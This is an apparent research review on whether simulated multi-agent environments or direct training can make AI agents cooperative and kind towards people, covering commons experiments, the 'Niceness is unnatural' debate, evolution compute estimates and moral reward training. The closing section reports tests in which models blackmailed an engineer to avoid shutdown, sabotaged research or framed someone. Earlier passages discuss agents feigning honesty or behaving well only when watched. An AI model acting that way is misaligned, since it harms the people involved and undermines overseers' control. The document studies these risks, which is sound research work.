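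*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the main findings for the fishery, using three runs per set-up. It also found that stronger models could lead weaker ones in the same group to behave more sustainably.

Later models often manage a shared resource well when all the agents have equal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a renewable pool of money for up to 12 rounds. In some games, one agent chose after seeing what the others had taken. This agent was either a "boss", which had the same limit as the others, or a "king", which could take everything that was left. The table shows the percentage of each game's five runs in which the pool lasted.

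| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

A king that empties the pool early also loses its own income from every later round, so doing this was a poor strategy even for a selfish king. Cooperation among equals was reliable in most of these models but fragile, because giving one agent more power often ended it.

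Agents that can make their own rules don't always prevent collapse. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in a similar fishery write laws as short programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of communities that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% with lawmaking, although this could be chance given the number of comparisons. When the lake could not feed everyone, lawmaking made almost no difference.

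During the shortage, agents often proposed expelling a member so that the rest could survive, then voted the proposal down. When Rehm put one such law to a vote in different forms, it won 8% of votes if a preview named the agent who would have to leave, but 55% if the removal would happen only in a later round. In a related test, adding one sentence to the prompt could raise the rate at which agents approved their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Wording therefore matters as much in these group decisions as in single games.

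### What the models knew beforehand

As in the single-game experiments, the models had already learned human norms from text, and their weights did not change during the runs. The only thing carried from one agent or round to the next was text, such as a written disposition, strategy or law. Without that text, an agent would go back to the model's usual behaviour, so the simulations can't show that an environment would create a lasting disposition to cooperate.

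Some of the cooperation has little to do with the simulated conditions. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six copies of a model 40 units each. The copies had ten rounds to put a combined 120 units into a shared fund, and if they fell short, they risked losing everything they had kept. Four of the five models tested contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. Most gave less once the prompt stated that only their own payoff mattered. If agents cooperate when they have nothing to gain from it, their cooperation in a simulated society is weak evidence that the society produced it.

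The same problem affects behaviour that looks instinctive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct? (2025)* reports that agents in a simulated foraging world reproduced without being told to, and suggests that they have an intrinsic drive. But the models had been trained on many descriptions of living things reproducing, and may have been imitating them. Zhou and colleagues note that their results agree with established theories of moral evolution. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from agents that had not been trained on human text, because the models' training data probably included discussions of those theories.

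Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tried to reduce this problem by not telling agents how their actions affected their payoffs. The agents had to learn from their own results and those of others, so they could not just recognise a textbook game. They had still learned from their training that people disapprove of overfishing and greed.

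One reply is that simulations using pretrained models are realistic, because developers would start with such models anyway. That is a good reason to use them to study how existing agents will behave together, but not to predict what further training in such a world would do. When Piche and colleagues trained language models by ordinary reinforcement learning in social dilemmas, the models lost much of their initial cooperativeness.

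Simulations with fixed models can still show which agents a selection method would favour. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from mixed groups to calculate which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of six that shared one fund, the model that contributed least did best, because whoever gives less than the others in a group keeps more. In a population of 30 divided into random groups, a model that gave exactly its fair share did best when the risk was moderate or high, because its groups reached the target more often. A company that kept the highest earner from each team of agents would therefore tend to select free riders, even if every agent started out cooperative.

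## Whether a cooperative environment would produce goodwill towards people

Agents that cooperate reliably with one another might still not care about people. Most developers would want goodwill, meaning concern for people's interests that doesn't depend on what people can do in return. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, sees little hope that social training would produce it.

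Soares (2022) opens *Niceness is unnatural* with an argument against his own position. The argument is that a young mind does better if it treats the agents around it well than if it crosses them, so perhaps such minds commonly grow up kind. Human history offers some support, since natural selection hasn't turned everyone into a sociopath, apparently because people can often spot partners who don't really care about them.

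Soares answers that other traits can serve the purpose that kindness served for our ancestors, that the details of human kindness are accidental, that empathy may depend on how human brains are built, and that an AI may discard its kindness once it reflects on its own goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares expand on parts of this argument in *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

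### Other ways to find allies

Kindness spread because kind people had more children than their less kind siblings. Presumably, kindness helped them win trust and form alliances. But an agent can also win trust by building a record of honesty, by letting others inspect its reasoning, or by merging with a potential ally. Software could do the last two far more easily than our ancestors could, so the pressure that favoured kindness in people might favour something else in AI.

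Weis and colleagues' agents fit this premise because they cooperated only when their partners responded to defection. But networks that small could hardly have developed kindness, so their behavior isn't evidence that a more complex mind would fail to develop it.

One commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* objects that nice values occur often and reliably in nature, and would retitle the essay "Niceness is contingent". But most help among animals goes to relatives or to those that might return it, so this help is weak evidence that evolution readily produces concern for outsiders. Another commenter points out that Soares only presumes that kindness worked by helping people form alliances, and wants experiments to test this.

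A third reply comes from a reviewer of posts on shard theory, which holds that values form during a lifetime of learning, as many separate drives that different situations trigger. The reviewer grants that kindness won't appear by default but argues that it has a basin of attraction, a range of starting points that all lead to it. If the basin is wide, a developer could make many small mistakes and still get a kind agent. But the reviewer doesn't expect evolution to produce one, and calls repeating our ancestors' selection pressures "a doomed plan".

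### The details of human kindness

A mind that wins allies by adopting some of their goals still has to settle how much of those goals to adopt, how long to stay patient, which kinds of cheating to watch for, and when to be friendly rather than just tolerant. Soares expects a very different mind to settle these matters differently, in ways that people might not recognise as kindness. For instance, power corrupts people, and a different type of power might corrupt an AI in a way that nobody knew to guard against.

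Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness is broad partly because our ancestors couldn't yet work out explicitly whom it was worth helping, so their feelings for friends, lovers and family blurred into general goodwill. Aliens who were better at mathematics before they formed large groups might have evolved more precise instincts, and treated someone who shared 50% of their genes quite differently from someone who shared 12.5%. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. They think an AI trained to solve artificial tasks and predict human text is much less likely than an alien species to develop such concern spontaneously.

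They add that culture shaped human values too. In their reading of history, the Christian belief that God made everyone helped to end most slavery, which suggests that moral progress depended on particular religious ideas. This is plausible, but history happened only once, so we can't tell whether other beliefs would have had the same effect.

The shard theory reviewer replies that these accidents matter only because they produced the design of the human mind, and that someone who understood the design could copy it without repeating the history. John Wentworth, whose ideas Soares was partly answering, thinks kindness and cooperation are more likely than human values as a whole to be concepts that many kinds of mind would arrive at. Wentworth isn't very confident of this, and agrees with Soares that the human versions may be specific to a world made up mainly of human minds.

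Much of the disagreement is about how sensitive the outcome is to such details, and one commenter asks Soares to argue directly that it is highly sensitive. The learning experiments are some evidence that it is, because changing the amount of exploration or the mix of partners was enough to turn cooperation into defection. But they measured moves in simple games, and an agent's concern for others could be more or less sensitive than its moves.

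### Empathy and shared brain design

People often wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that our ancestors needed to predict one another, and that the easiest way was to imagine being the other person, using their own brains as a template. People don't fully separate the feelings they imagine from their own, so seeing someone else in pain hurts a little.

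An AI has no toes or pain signals, and it doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use as a template. It has to learn to model people as unlike itself, so it may predict their pain accurately without feeling anything that works like pain. Soares offers this as one example of how a difference in design could lead to different values under the same training, and doesn't claim that AI will definitely lack empathy.

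The shard theory reviewer answers that if empathy requires modelling others with the same circuits as oneself, developers should build AI that way. The reviewer also expects machine learning to reuse circuits like this without much help. That seems reasonable for agents of the same design, which could use themselves as templates for one another, as people do. They would be much worse templates for humans. On this account, raising similar agents together could produce real empathy among them that doesn't extend to people.

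### What an agent might do on reflection

A capable AI may notice that its goals conflict and try to make them consistent. In one of Soares's examples, an AI feels kindly towards a smiling person in front of its camera but not towards people it can't see. The AI could resolve this inconsistency by extending its kindness to everyone or by dropping it. Soares compares this to a person who enjoys sneering at opponents but has a slight doubt about it. On reflection, the person may side with the doubt, even though the pleasure is much stronger.

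The reviewer replies that an agent that values altruism, and endorses valuing it, will avoid changes that it expects to destroy that value. This is a good answer for an agent that has reached that point, but the reviewer concedes that getting it there is probably hard, because a half-formed value may not survive the agent's first attempts to tidy up its goals. Another commenter proposes keeping the agent in a secure simulation so that it can't modify itself, but this protects the value only while the agent stays there.

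Experiments have barely tested this premise. When Liu and colleagues had language models reason before choosing, cooperation usually fell further as the visible history grew. Thinking about a move in a game is very different from revising one's values, but the result shows that an agent that cooperates unreflectively may stop cooperating when it thinks more.

### Designing innate drives by hand

Some of Soares's critics say that AI developers should copy human development rather than human evolution. A child starts with innate drives and acquires values from experience within a single lifetime. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a developer can't just raise an AI like a child, because the way upbringing affects people depends on the brains they have. A developer who wants to copy the way children acquire values therefore has to give the AI suitable innate drives, either by searching for them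 or by designing them.

Steven Byrnes studies the safety of hypothetical AI that learns the way the brain does. In a comment on *Niceness is unnatural*, Byrnes strongly agrees with Soares that searching over innate drives is a bad way to get a kind AI. In such a search, a program tries many sets of drives, raises an agent with each set in a shared world, and keeps the sets whose agents do best. Byrnes points to three objections set out in a series on brain-like AGI.

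The first is that social living doesn't reliably produce one temperament. Chimpanzees and wolves react with aggression much more readily than humans and bonobos, though all four are highly social. Small differences in how power works within a group seem to affect which instincts evolve, so a developer would find it hard to get the right ones by adjusting a simulated world.

Byrnes's second objection is that agents rewarded for cooperating with other AIs would develop social instincts towards those AIs, but not necessarily towards people, just as humans can love their families and still run factory farms. His third is that human social instincts are not a good enough target, because they include jealousy and bloodlust, which we wouldn't want in a powerful AI.

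In February 2026 Byrnes added that a search can only find designs that its settings allow, and all of those designs might produce an AI that is callous towards people. For example, if a program could adjust only the strength of an agent's curiosity, hunger and fear, it might never find a combination that made the agent care about anyone. Someone would have to work out what a good design looks like before starting the search, which is most of the work that the search was supposed to save.

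In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes the alternative of figuring out how human social instincts work, editing them, and writing the edited version into the AI. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that a single brain circuit produces both compassion for people we like and spite towards people we don't. A programmer could keep one and leave out the other. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, sorts the main drives as follows.

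| Drive | What the person finds rewarding | Put it in an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | A friend's happiness | Yes |
| Approval | A friend's good opinion of them | Yes |
| Schadenfreude | An enemy's suffering | No |
| Provocation | Upsetting an enemy | No |

Byrnes would keep two drives, sympathy and a desire for approval, but each is risky alone. An AI driven only by sympathy might strap everyone to a table and drug them into bliss. A desire for approval counteracts this because it leads people to respect others' wishes and take pride in their own honesty. But an AI driven only by that desire may find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest.

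Byrnes also worries that good conduct may depend on some chance of getting caught, and that this chance would disappear if an AI became vastly more powerful than people. After arguing both sides, Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive that imbalance of power, but only if developers set them up correctly. Nobody knows how strong each drive should be, and Byrnes describes the work as a search for plans that are merely "doomed" instead of "super-doomed".

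This approach is closer to direct training than to environment design, because the drives explicitly reward concern for people. Its main advantage is that a developer could direct an AI's sympathy towards humans from the start. Human brains seem to recognise other people partly by innate cues such as faces and voices, and a developer could use the same cues because existing software can already detect them.

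### Agents that treat people as outsiders

A thousand agents could be trained together in a simulated world with no people in it, and learn to share resources, keep promises and never exploit one another, even when unobserved. If a company then put them to work among people, each factor that might have sustained their cooperation would extend to people only under certain conditions.

| What sustained cooperation | When it would cover people |
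|---|---|
| Relatedness or shared reward | When people's gains count towards the agents' reward |
| Repeated dealings | While people can give or withhold enough |
| Reputation | When other agents care how an agent treats people |
| Competition between groups | When people belong to the agent's group |

Agents that cooperate because they expect to meet again could stop cooperating with people as they become more capable. Suppose that an agent loses 1 point by helping, and has a 90% chance of meeting the same partner again. Under the rule for repeated games, helping is worthwhile if 0.9 times the value of the partner's help is more than 1. It is clearly worthwhile to help another agent whose help is worth 5 points, but not quite worthwhile to help a person whose help is worth 1. The value of the person's help would probably fall further as the agents learned to do more for themselves. A person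 who can switch the agent off gives it an additional reason to help, but only while the switch works.

An evolving population can also learn to discriminate without being instructed to. Nautilus' *Is Tribalism a Natural Malfunction* describes a simulation in which simple decision-making machines played a prisoner's dilemma, and those that lacked a shared code did badly. People would be in a similar position among agents that recognised each other by signals learned in training.

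Goodwill could reach further than self-interest, as it does when people rescue stray animals, but how far would depend on what exactly the agents had learned to care about. In their simulated world, an agent that helps any thinking being would behave the same way and earn the same rewards as one that helps only agents like itself, or one that helps only those who can repay it. Training therefore gives no reason to expect agents that help any thinking being. Byrnes thinks it is impossible to say in advance whether the trained agents would see people as friends, outsiders, or objects to which social feelings don't apply.

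A developer could add human characters to the simulated world, as Ngo proposes. The agents would then probably recognise real people as beings with minds, but they could do so and still exploit them. It would be harder to teach agents to help people who can never help them in return. Such help reduces an agent's reward, so ordinary training would tend to remove it. Rewarding the agents for helping would preserve the behaviour, but the developer would then be training it directly instead of letting it emerge from cooperation.

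Reputation is the most promising way around this. If agents chose partners partly by how those partners treated the weak, agents would benefit from being kind to the weak. Byrnes describes something similar in people, who learn that compassionate friends are good to have and come to take pride in being compassionate themselves. However, agents that could inspect each other's reasoning wouldn't need to judge character this way, which raises Soares's first premise again. Agents might also be kind only when others could see them.

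Goodwill towards people is more likely if people select which AIs reproduce. *The Selfish Machine* argues that even in a ruthless market, people who breed AIs may favour docility and obedience, as breeders of domestic animals do. It accepts that AIs could become very dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision. Docility is a different trait from goodwill, but it at least concerns how AIs behave towards people, whereas agents in a closed simulation would be selected only for how they treat each other.

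Agents that treat people as outsiders also won't necessarily attack them. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that AIs whose goals conflict with ours would most likely cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us, since groups with conflicting goals have often coexisted without catastrophe. That record is less reassuring where one side was far stronger and wanted what the other had. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice* summarises the view of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who finds it plausible that AI will be at least somewhat nice to us, as people are to animals. People do make real sacrifices to protect some animals, but they also destroy habitats and farm billions of animals in poor conditions, so if AIs were about as nice to us, our treatment would depend heavily on what else they wanted.

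## What it would cost to repeat evolution on computers

A developer who wants an environment to produce cooperation also has to pay to run it. The most ambitious version would repeat animal evolution on a computer. In a 2020 draft report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation repeating evolution would take. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, then used several biological quantities to guess how much computation it would take to train a general intelligence. The largest is the evolution anchor, the total computation that all nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans.

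### Cotra's estimate

Cotra estimated evolution's total computation by multiplying its duration by the rate at which animals computed. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition.

The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any moment and that the average one was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second. That gives 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP per second for all animals together, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

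Including bigger brains barely changes the result. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second each would add 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, which is less than the worms' total, and people didn't exist for nearly all of evolutionary history.

Cotra gave this anchor only 10% weight and regarded it as close to an upper limit. It is also an estimate for human-level intelligence, not for cooperation, since yeast and amoebae cooperate without neurons. It matters most to someone who thinks that humanlike cooperation requires humanlike minds and both must come from the same process.

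### What the estimate leaves out

Neurons respond to what happens around them, so a simulation also needs a world. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Nuño Sempere argues that Cotra left out the computation this requires and that the error could be many orders of magnitude. Sempere doesn't know how detailed the world would have to be. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, while simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere might be far beyond any current supercomputer.

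The total computation depends heavily on how many animals can share a simulated world. One Minecraft world running for 10^16 seconds would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible. But a Minecraft world takes 50 million times as much computation as a nematode, so if each of the 10^21 animals needed its own world, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP. A blogger who proposed simulating every atom estimated 10^60 FLOP.

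Ege Erdil tried to avoid these choices by starting from energy, in an estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt describe in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Erasing one bit of information at 3 kelvin physically requires at least about 3 × 10^-23 joules. Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough for roughly 10^47 erasures. Erdil then reduced this number for four reasons.

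| Reason | Reduction |
|---|---|
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 10^2 to 10^3 |
| Real systems use far more energy than the minimum | 10^4 to 10^5 |
| Most of the energy plays no part in evolution | 10^2 to 10^3 |
| Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 | 10^2 |

Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The total could range from 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP, depending on whether all the low or all the high reductions are used.

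Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of a human body and got an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. This looks like a mistake. A body that uses 100 watts and has a brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second performs 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, Earth's energy budget would yield about 4 × 10^37 FLOP in one year and 4 × 10^46 in a billion years. Their best guess, 2 × 10^37, is close to the one-year figure, so they seem to have counted one year of energy instead of a billion. With the full billion years included, the energy method gives a ceiling well above Cotra's estimate and does little to narrow it.

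### Evolution as a wasteful search

There are also good reasons to think that 10^41 is far too high. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that much of natural selection was for traits other than intelligence, such as those involved in the endless contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. In a dangerous environment, a clever animal often dies before its cleverness gives it an advantage. An engineer could avoid these inefficiencies and arrange tasks from easy to hard.

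Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say how much computation an engineer would save, but it might be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Cutting Cotra's figure by 25 orders of magnitude leaves 10^16 FLOP, which a laptop can do in a few hours, so a saving that large seems implausible. But Shulman and Bostrom's own estimate of evolution's computation was much higher than Cotra's. They estimated that 10^25 neurons were alive at once. Simulating that many neurons for a billion years would take about 3 × 10^44 FLOP with a very simple model that uses 1,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, and millions of times more with a highly detailed model.

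Existing AI is the best evidence that evolution wasted computation. In Cotra's calculation, animals performed 10^25 FLOP every second. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, so a model that can write essays used about as much computation as two seconds of evolution. This comparison somewhat overstates the waste, because GPT-4 learned from text written by people, whom evolution had already produced. A developer who starts from random networks in an empty world has no such text to train on.

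### The gap from today's training runs

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Cotra's estimate is at least 10^15 times as large.

How long it would take to close that gap depends on which trends we assume will continue. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 38 years, since 2.5^38 is roughly 10^15. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity is growing faster. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's forecast, combines growth in computation with improvements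 in algorithms.

| What grows | Growth per year | Years to gain a factor of 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 38 |
| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3-fold | 29 |
| Training computation, adjusted for better algorithms | 10.7-fold | 15 |

These numbers illustrate the size of the gap and are not forecasts. Chip sales don't measure the compute used in a training run, and better ways of training language models may not reduce the compute a simulated ecosystem needs. Such growth also can't last for decades. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spends close to $40 billion a year on compute. If that spending kept quadrupling every year, it would exceed the output of the world economy within six years.

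The starting figure is even less certain than the growth rate. With Erdil's 10^45, the wait at 2.5-fold growth becomes 48 years. If engineers could cut Cotra's figure by ten orders of magnitude, the wait would fall to about 13 years, which would still fail Hubinger's standard because no developer is that far ahead of its rivals.

### Paying for the runs that fail

All of this is the price of one run, and the run might not produce cooperation. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

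1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one run in ten succeeds, a developer needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of getting at least one cooperative population. If the amount of computing a developer can afford grows 2.5-fold a year, a 22-fold increase in cost adds only about three years to the wait, so failed runs are a minor part of the cost of replaying evolution. They matter much more for smaller simulations that a developer could afford.

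The developer also has to find out which run succeeded. A test might pass every cooperative population but also 5% of the uncooperative ones.

| Share of runs that succeed | Runs needed for a 90% chance of a success | Share of passing runs that are really failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5% |
| 10% | 22 | 31% |
| 1% | 230 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 98% |

The rarer success is, the larger the share of apparent successes that are false positives. If only one run in a hundred succeeds, a developer who picks a run that passed the test will usually pick a bad one, even if most researchers would consider the test good. More computation allows more runs, but it can't by itself make the test more accurate.

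The calculation also treats the runs as independent attempts with the same chance of success. If the environment has a flaw that makes cooperation impossible, all 22 runs will fail. The developer would then have to vary the environment, and trying 20 designs 22 times each would take 440 runs.

### What our own existence tells us about the odds

It would help to know beforehand how often a run of evolution produces a highly cooperative and intelligent species. The one complete run that we can examine did, but Shulman and Bostrom explain that this may tell us very little about the success rate because of an observation selection effect. However rarely intelligence evolves, everyone who asks about it lives on a planet where it did.

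Suppose intelligent life arises on either one in ten suitable planets or one in a million, and we initially consider both equally likely. Philosophers disagree about how our own existence should change those odds. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers. The odds then stay even, because all observers come from planets where evolution succeeded, whichever hypothesis is true. Under the self-indication assumption, we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. The first hypothesis implies 100,000 times as many observers as the second, so the odds become 100,000 to 1 in its favour.

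The second approach would be good news for a developer, but it settles the matter with almost no biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that it also makes us certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if we initially gave that idea any probability above zero. Anyone who finds that hard to accept needs evidence undistorted by the selection effect.

Traits that evolved outside our own line of descent provide some evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, because we would exist whether or not they had evolved. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved good memories and the use of tools. That suggests these abilities aren't extremely hard to evolve from such a starting point. However, the shared ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once and may have needed a great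 deal of luck.

The same reasoning applies to cooperation if only cooperative species develop science. In that case, our willingness to work with strangers is poor evidence of how easily such cooperation evolves. The repeated evolution of eusociality in insects is better evidence, because we could exist without ants. However, it shows how often family colonies evolve, not how often societies of strangers do.

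If intelligence evolved on Earth through luck that other planets lacked, repeating evolution would take more computation, because a developer would also have to simulate the planets where intelligence never evolved. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil estimated that this would multiply the computation by at most a million, and thought the correction might be unnecessary. In the model Erdil used, the steps that need extraordinary luck are spread fairly evenly through history, so the last would have come about 300 million years ago. The abilities that distinguish humans are much more recent, which is some evidence that they didn't need such luck, but this inference depends entirely on the model.

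### Simulating only the social part

The strongest reply to these figures is that nobody needs to repeat all of evolution. A pretrained language model already has language, some ability to plan and a detailed picture of human life. A developer could start with such a model and simulate only the social conditions that might make it cooperative.

Skipping the early stages of evolution would not make the simulation feasible if the agents still needed brains like ours. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that fewer than 10 million people were alive at any time before farming. Simulating 10 million people at 10^15 FLOP per second each for the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed would take 10^35 FLOP, a billion times more than today's training runs. A feasible simulation would have to use far fewer agents and run them for far less time.

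Published experiments give an idea of how few might be enough. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the agents needed about 380 million games to reach the fifth strategy. If there were four agents, 250 moves per game and a network of two million parameters (its adjustable numbers), that is about 4 × 10^11 moves and 10^19 FLOP. For a language model, suppose 100 billion active parameters and 100 tokens (pieces of words) per move. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes about 6, so each move takes about 8 × 10^13 FLOP.

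| Training run | One run | 22 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek with small networks | 10^19 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Language model, a million 100-round games for two players | 2 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Language model, as many moves as in hide-and-seek | 3 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^26 |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even so, 22 runs of a million games each would use less than 1% of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Only the amount in the last row would strain a large company. A model that can already follow the rules should also need far fewer games than a random network.

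Long relationships could push the required compute back up. One of the main uncertainties in Cotra's report is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. In Epoch AI's summary, moving from seconds or minutes of experience to months or years raises the estimated training compute from about 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP. Cooperation may need the longer spans, because a good reputation or a betrayed friendship can take a long time to have its effect. If each game had to last 100,000 rounds instead of 100, the million games would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP per run, and 22 runs would take about 3.5 times as much compute as a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

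Starting from a pretrained model also weakens the argument from evolution. Natural selection shaped human motives and abilities together, over a very long time. Here a model would get most of its abilities, and perhaps its motives, from text, and then spend a comparatively short time among other agents. Ngo worries that a brief final phase of training may not change what the long earlier phase established, and that worry applies to this plan too. Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning in social dilemmas made language models greedier. Direct training can start from the same pretrained models, so a social phase that takes this little compute would have to compete with it mainly on results.

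## How well direct training produces cooperative behaviour

In its simplest form, direct training adds a reward for fairness, or for other agents' welfare, to the points an agent earns in a game. The same questions apply to it as to environment design: how reliably it works, whether the behaviour persists when conditions change, what else the agent learns, who benefits and what the trade-offs are.

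### Rewards for fairness and welfare

Edward Hughes and colleagues gave small learning agents a dislike of inequality in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). In a simple two-player version of this idea, an agent that earns x while its partner earns y receives a total reward of

x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The parameter α sets the agent's penalty for getting less reward than others, which resembles envy, and β sets its penalty for getting more, which resembles guilt.

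With the standard payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that feels guilt gets 3 for cooperating with a cooperator and 5 − 5β for defecting, so it does better to cooperate if β exceeds 0.4. Guilt this strong turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, because the agent still does better to defect against a defector, where it is never ahead and so feels no guilt.

This may be why guilt worked only when enough of the agents had it. In a game where agents had to clean up waste, two agents in groups of five guilty agents ended up doing most of the cleaning, and the group earned a high total reward. Envy worked even when only a few agents had it, because they punished defection as it happened. Hughes and colleagues found that guilt was better at getting agents to contribute to the group, while envy was better at stopping them from overusing a shared resource.

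These extra rewards stopped helping when the experimenters delayed them, which suggests that they had helped largely by giving agents an early signal about harm that would otherwise show up much later. The envy reward that deters free riders could also produce antisocial punishment, because an envious agent gains by pulling down anyone who is ahead, including those who got ahead honestly.

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents different preferences about how rewards should be divided between themselves and others. In two games, agents trained in mixed populations scored higher and generalised better than agents whose partners all shared one preference. Even when agents were directly rewarded for concern for others, their performance still depended on which partners they trained with.

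### Moral rewards for language models

According to *MoralReason* (2025), Tennant and colleagues used similar moral rewards to train language models in social dilemmas. Some rewards were utilitarian, meaning they depended on the outcome for everyone, and others were deontological, meaning they depended on whether the agent followed a rule.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how differently utilitarian and deontological rewards can work. Suppose the utilitarian reward is the two players' total payoff, and the deontological reward is the agent's own payoff, minus 3 points if it defects against a cooperator. Each cell in the table gives the reward for cooperating, then the reward for defecting.

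| Reward | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Total payoff | 6 or 5 | 5 or 2 |
| Own payoff, with the penalty | 3 or 2 | 0 or 1 |

Rewarding an agent for the total payoff encourages it to cooperate with everyone, including partners that exploit it. Penalising it only for defecting against cooperative partners lets it still defend itself against the others. But if all the payoffs become ten times larger and the penalty stays at 3 points, the agent gains 20 points by defecting against a cooperator, which is more than the penalty takes away.

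Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) derive a general version of this problem in *Alignment by Socialization*. If an agent weighs its task against a rule of conduct using fixed weights, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even when people would never want the agent to break it.

Tennant and colleagues found that their trained model also behaved morally in other games. *MoralReason* gives two reasons to doubt that this shows much generalisation: the training took many steps, and the new games were similar to the old ones. Liu and colleagues' Mistral model is a slightly better example, since training on reasoning about a public goods game made it cooperate in a trust game. Even that result is far from showing that a model would treat people well in ordinary work.

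Direct training can also produce selfish behaviour, depending on the choices in the training data. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best choices for a purely selfish player and for a *homo moralis*, who gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way, and trained GPT-4o on each set. With the standard payoffs, a *homo moralis* cooperates with everyone once that weight exceeds one half, so a developer who set the weight too low would train the model to defect.

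Prompts are a weak substitute for direct training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that language models in repeated dilemmas often failed to behave morally when doing so lowered their payoffs, even if the prompt described the situation in moral terms.

### Teaching a model why

The most detailed evidence from deployed models concerns misconduct, not cooperation in games. In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. (One of the researchers is Evan Hubinger, whose 2020 overview included the proposal to grow cooperation in a suitable environment.)

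Three tests measured how often the model resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate across the three.

| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also discusses its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
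| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

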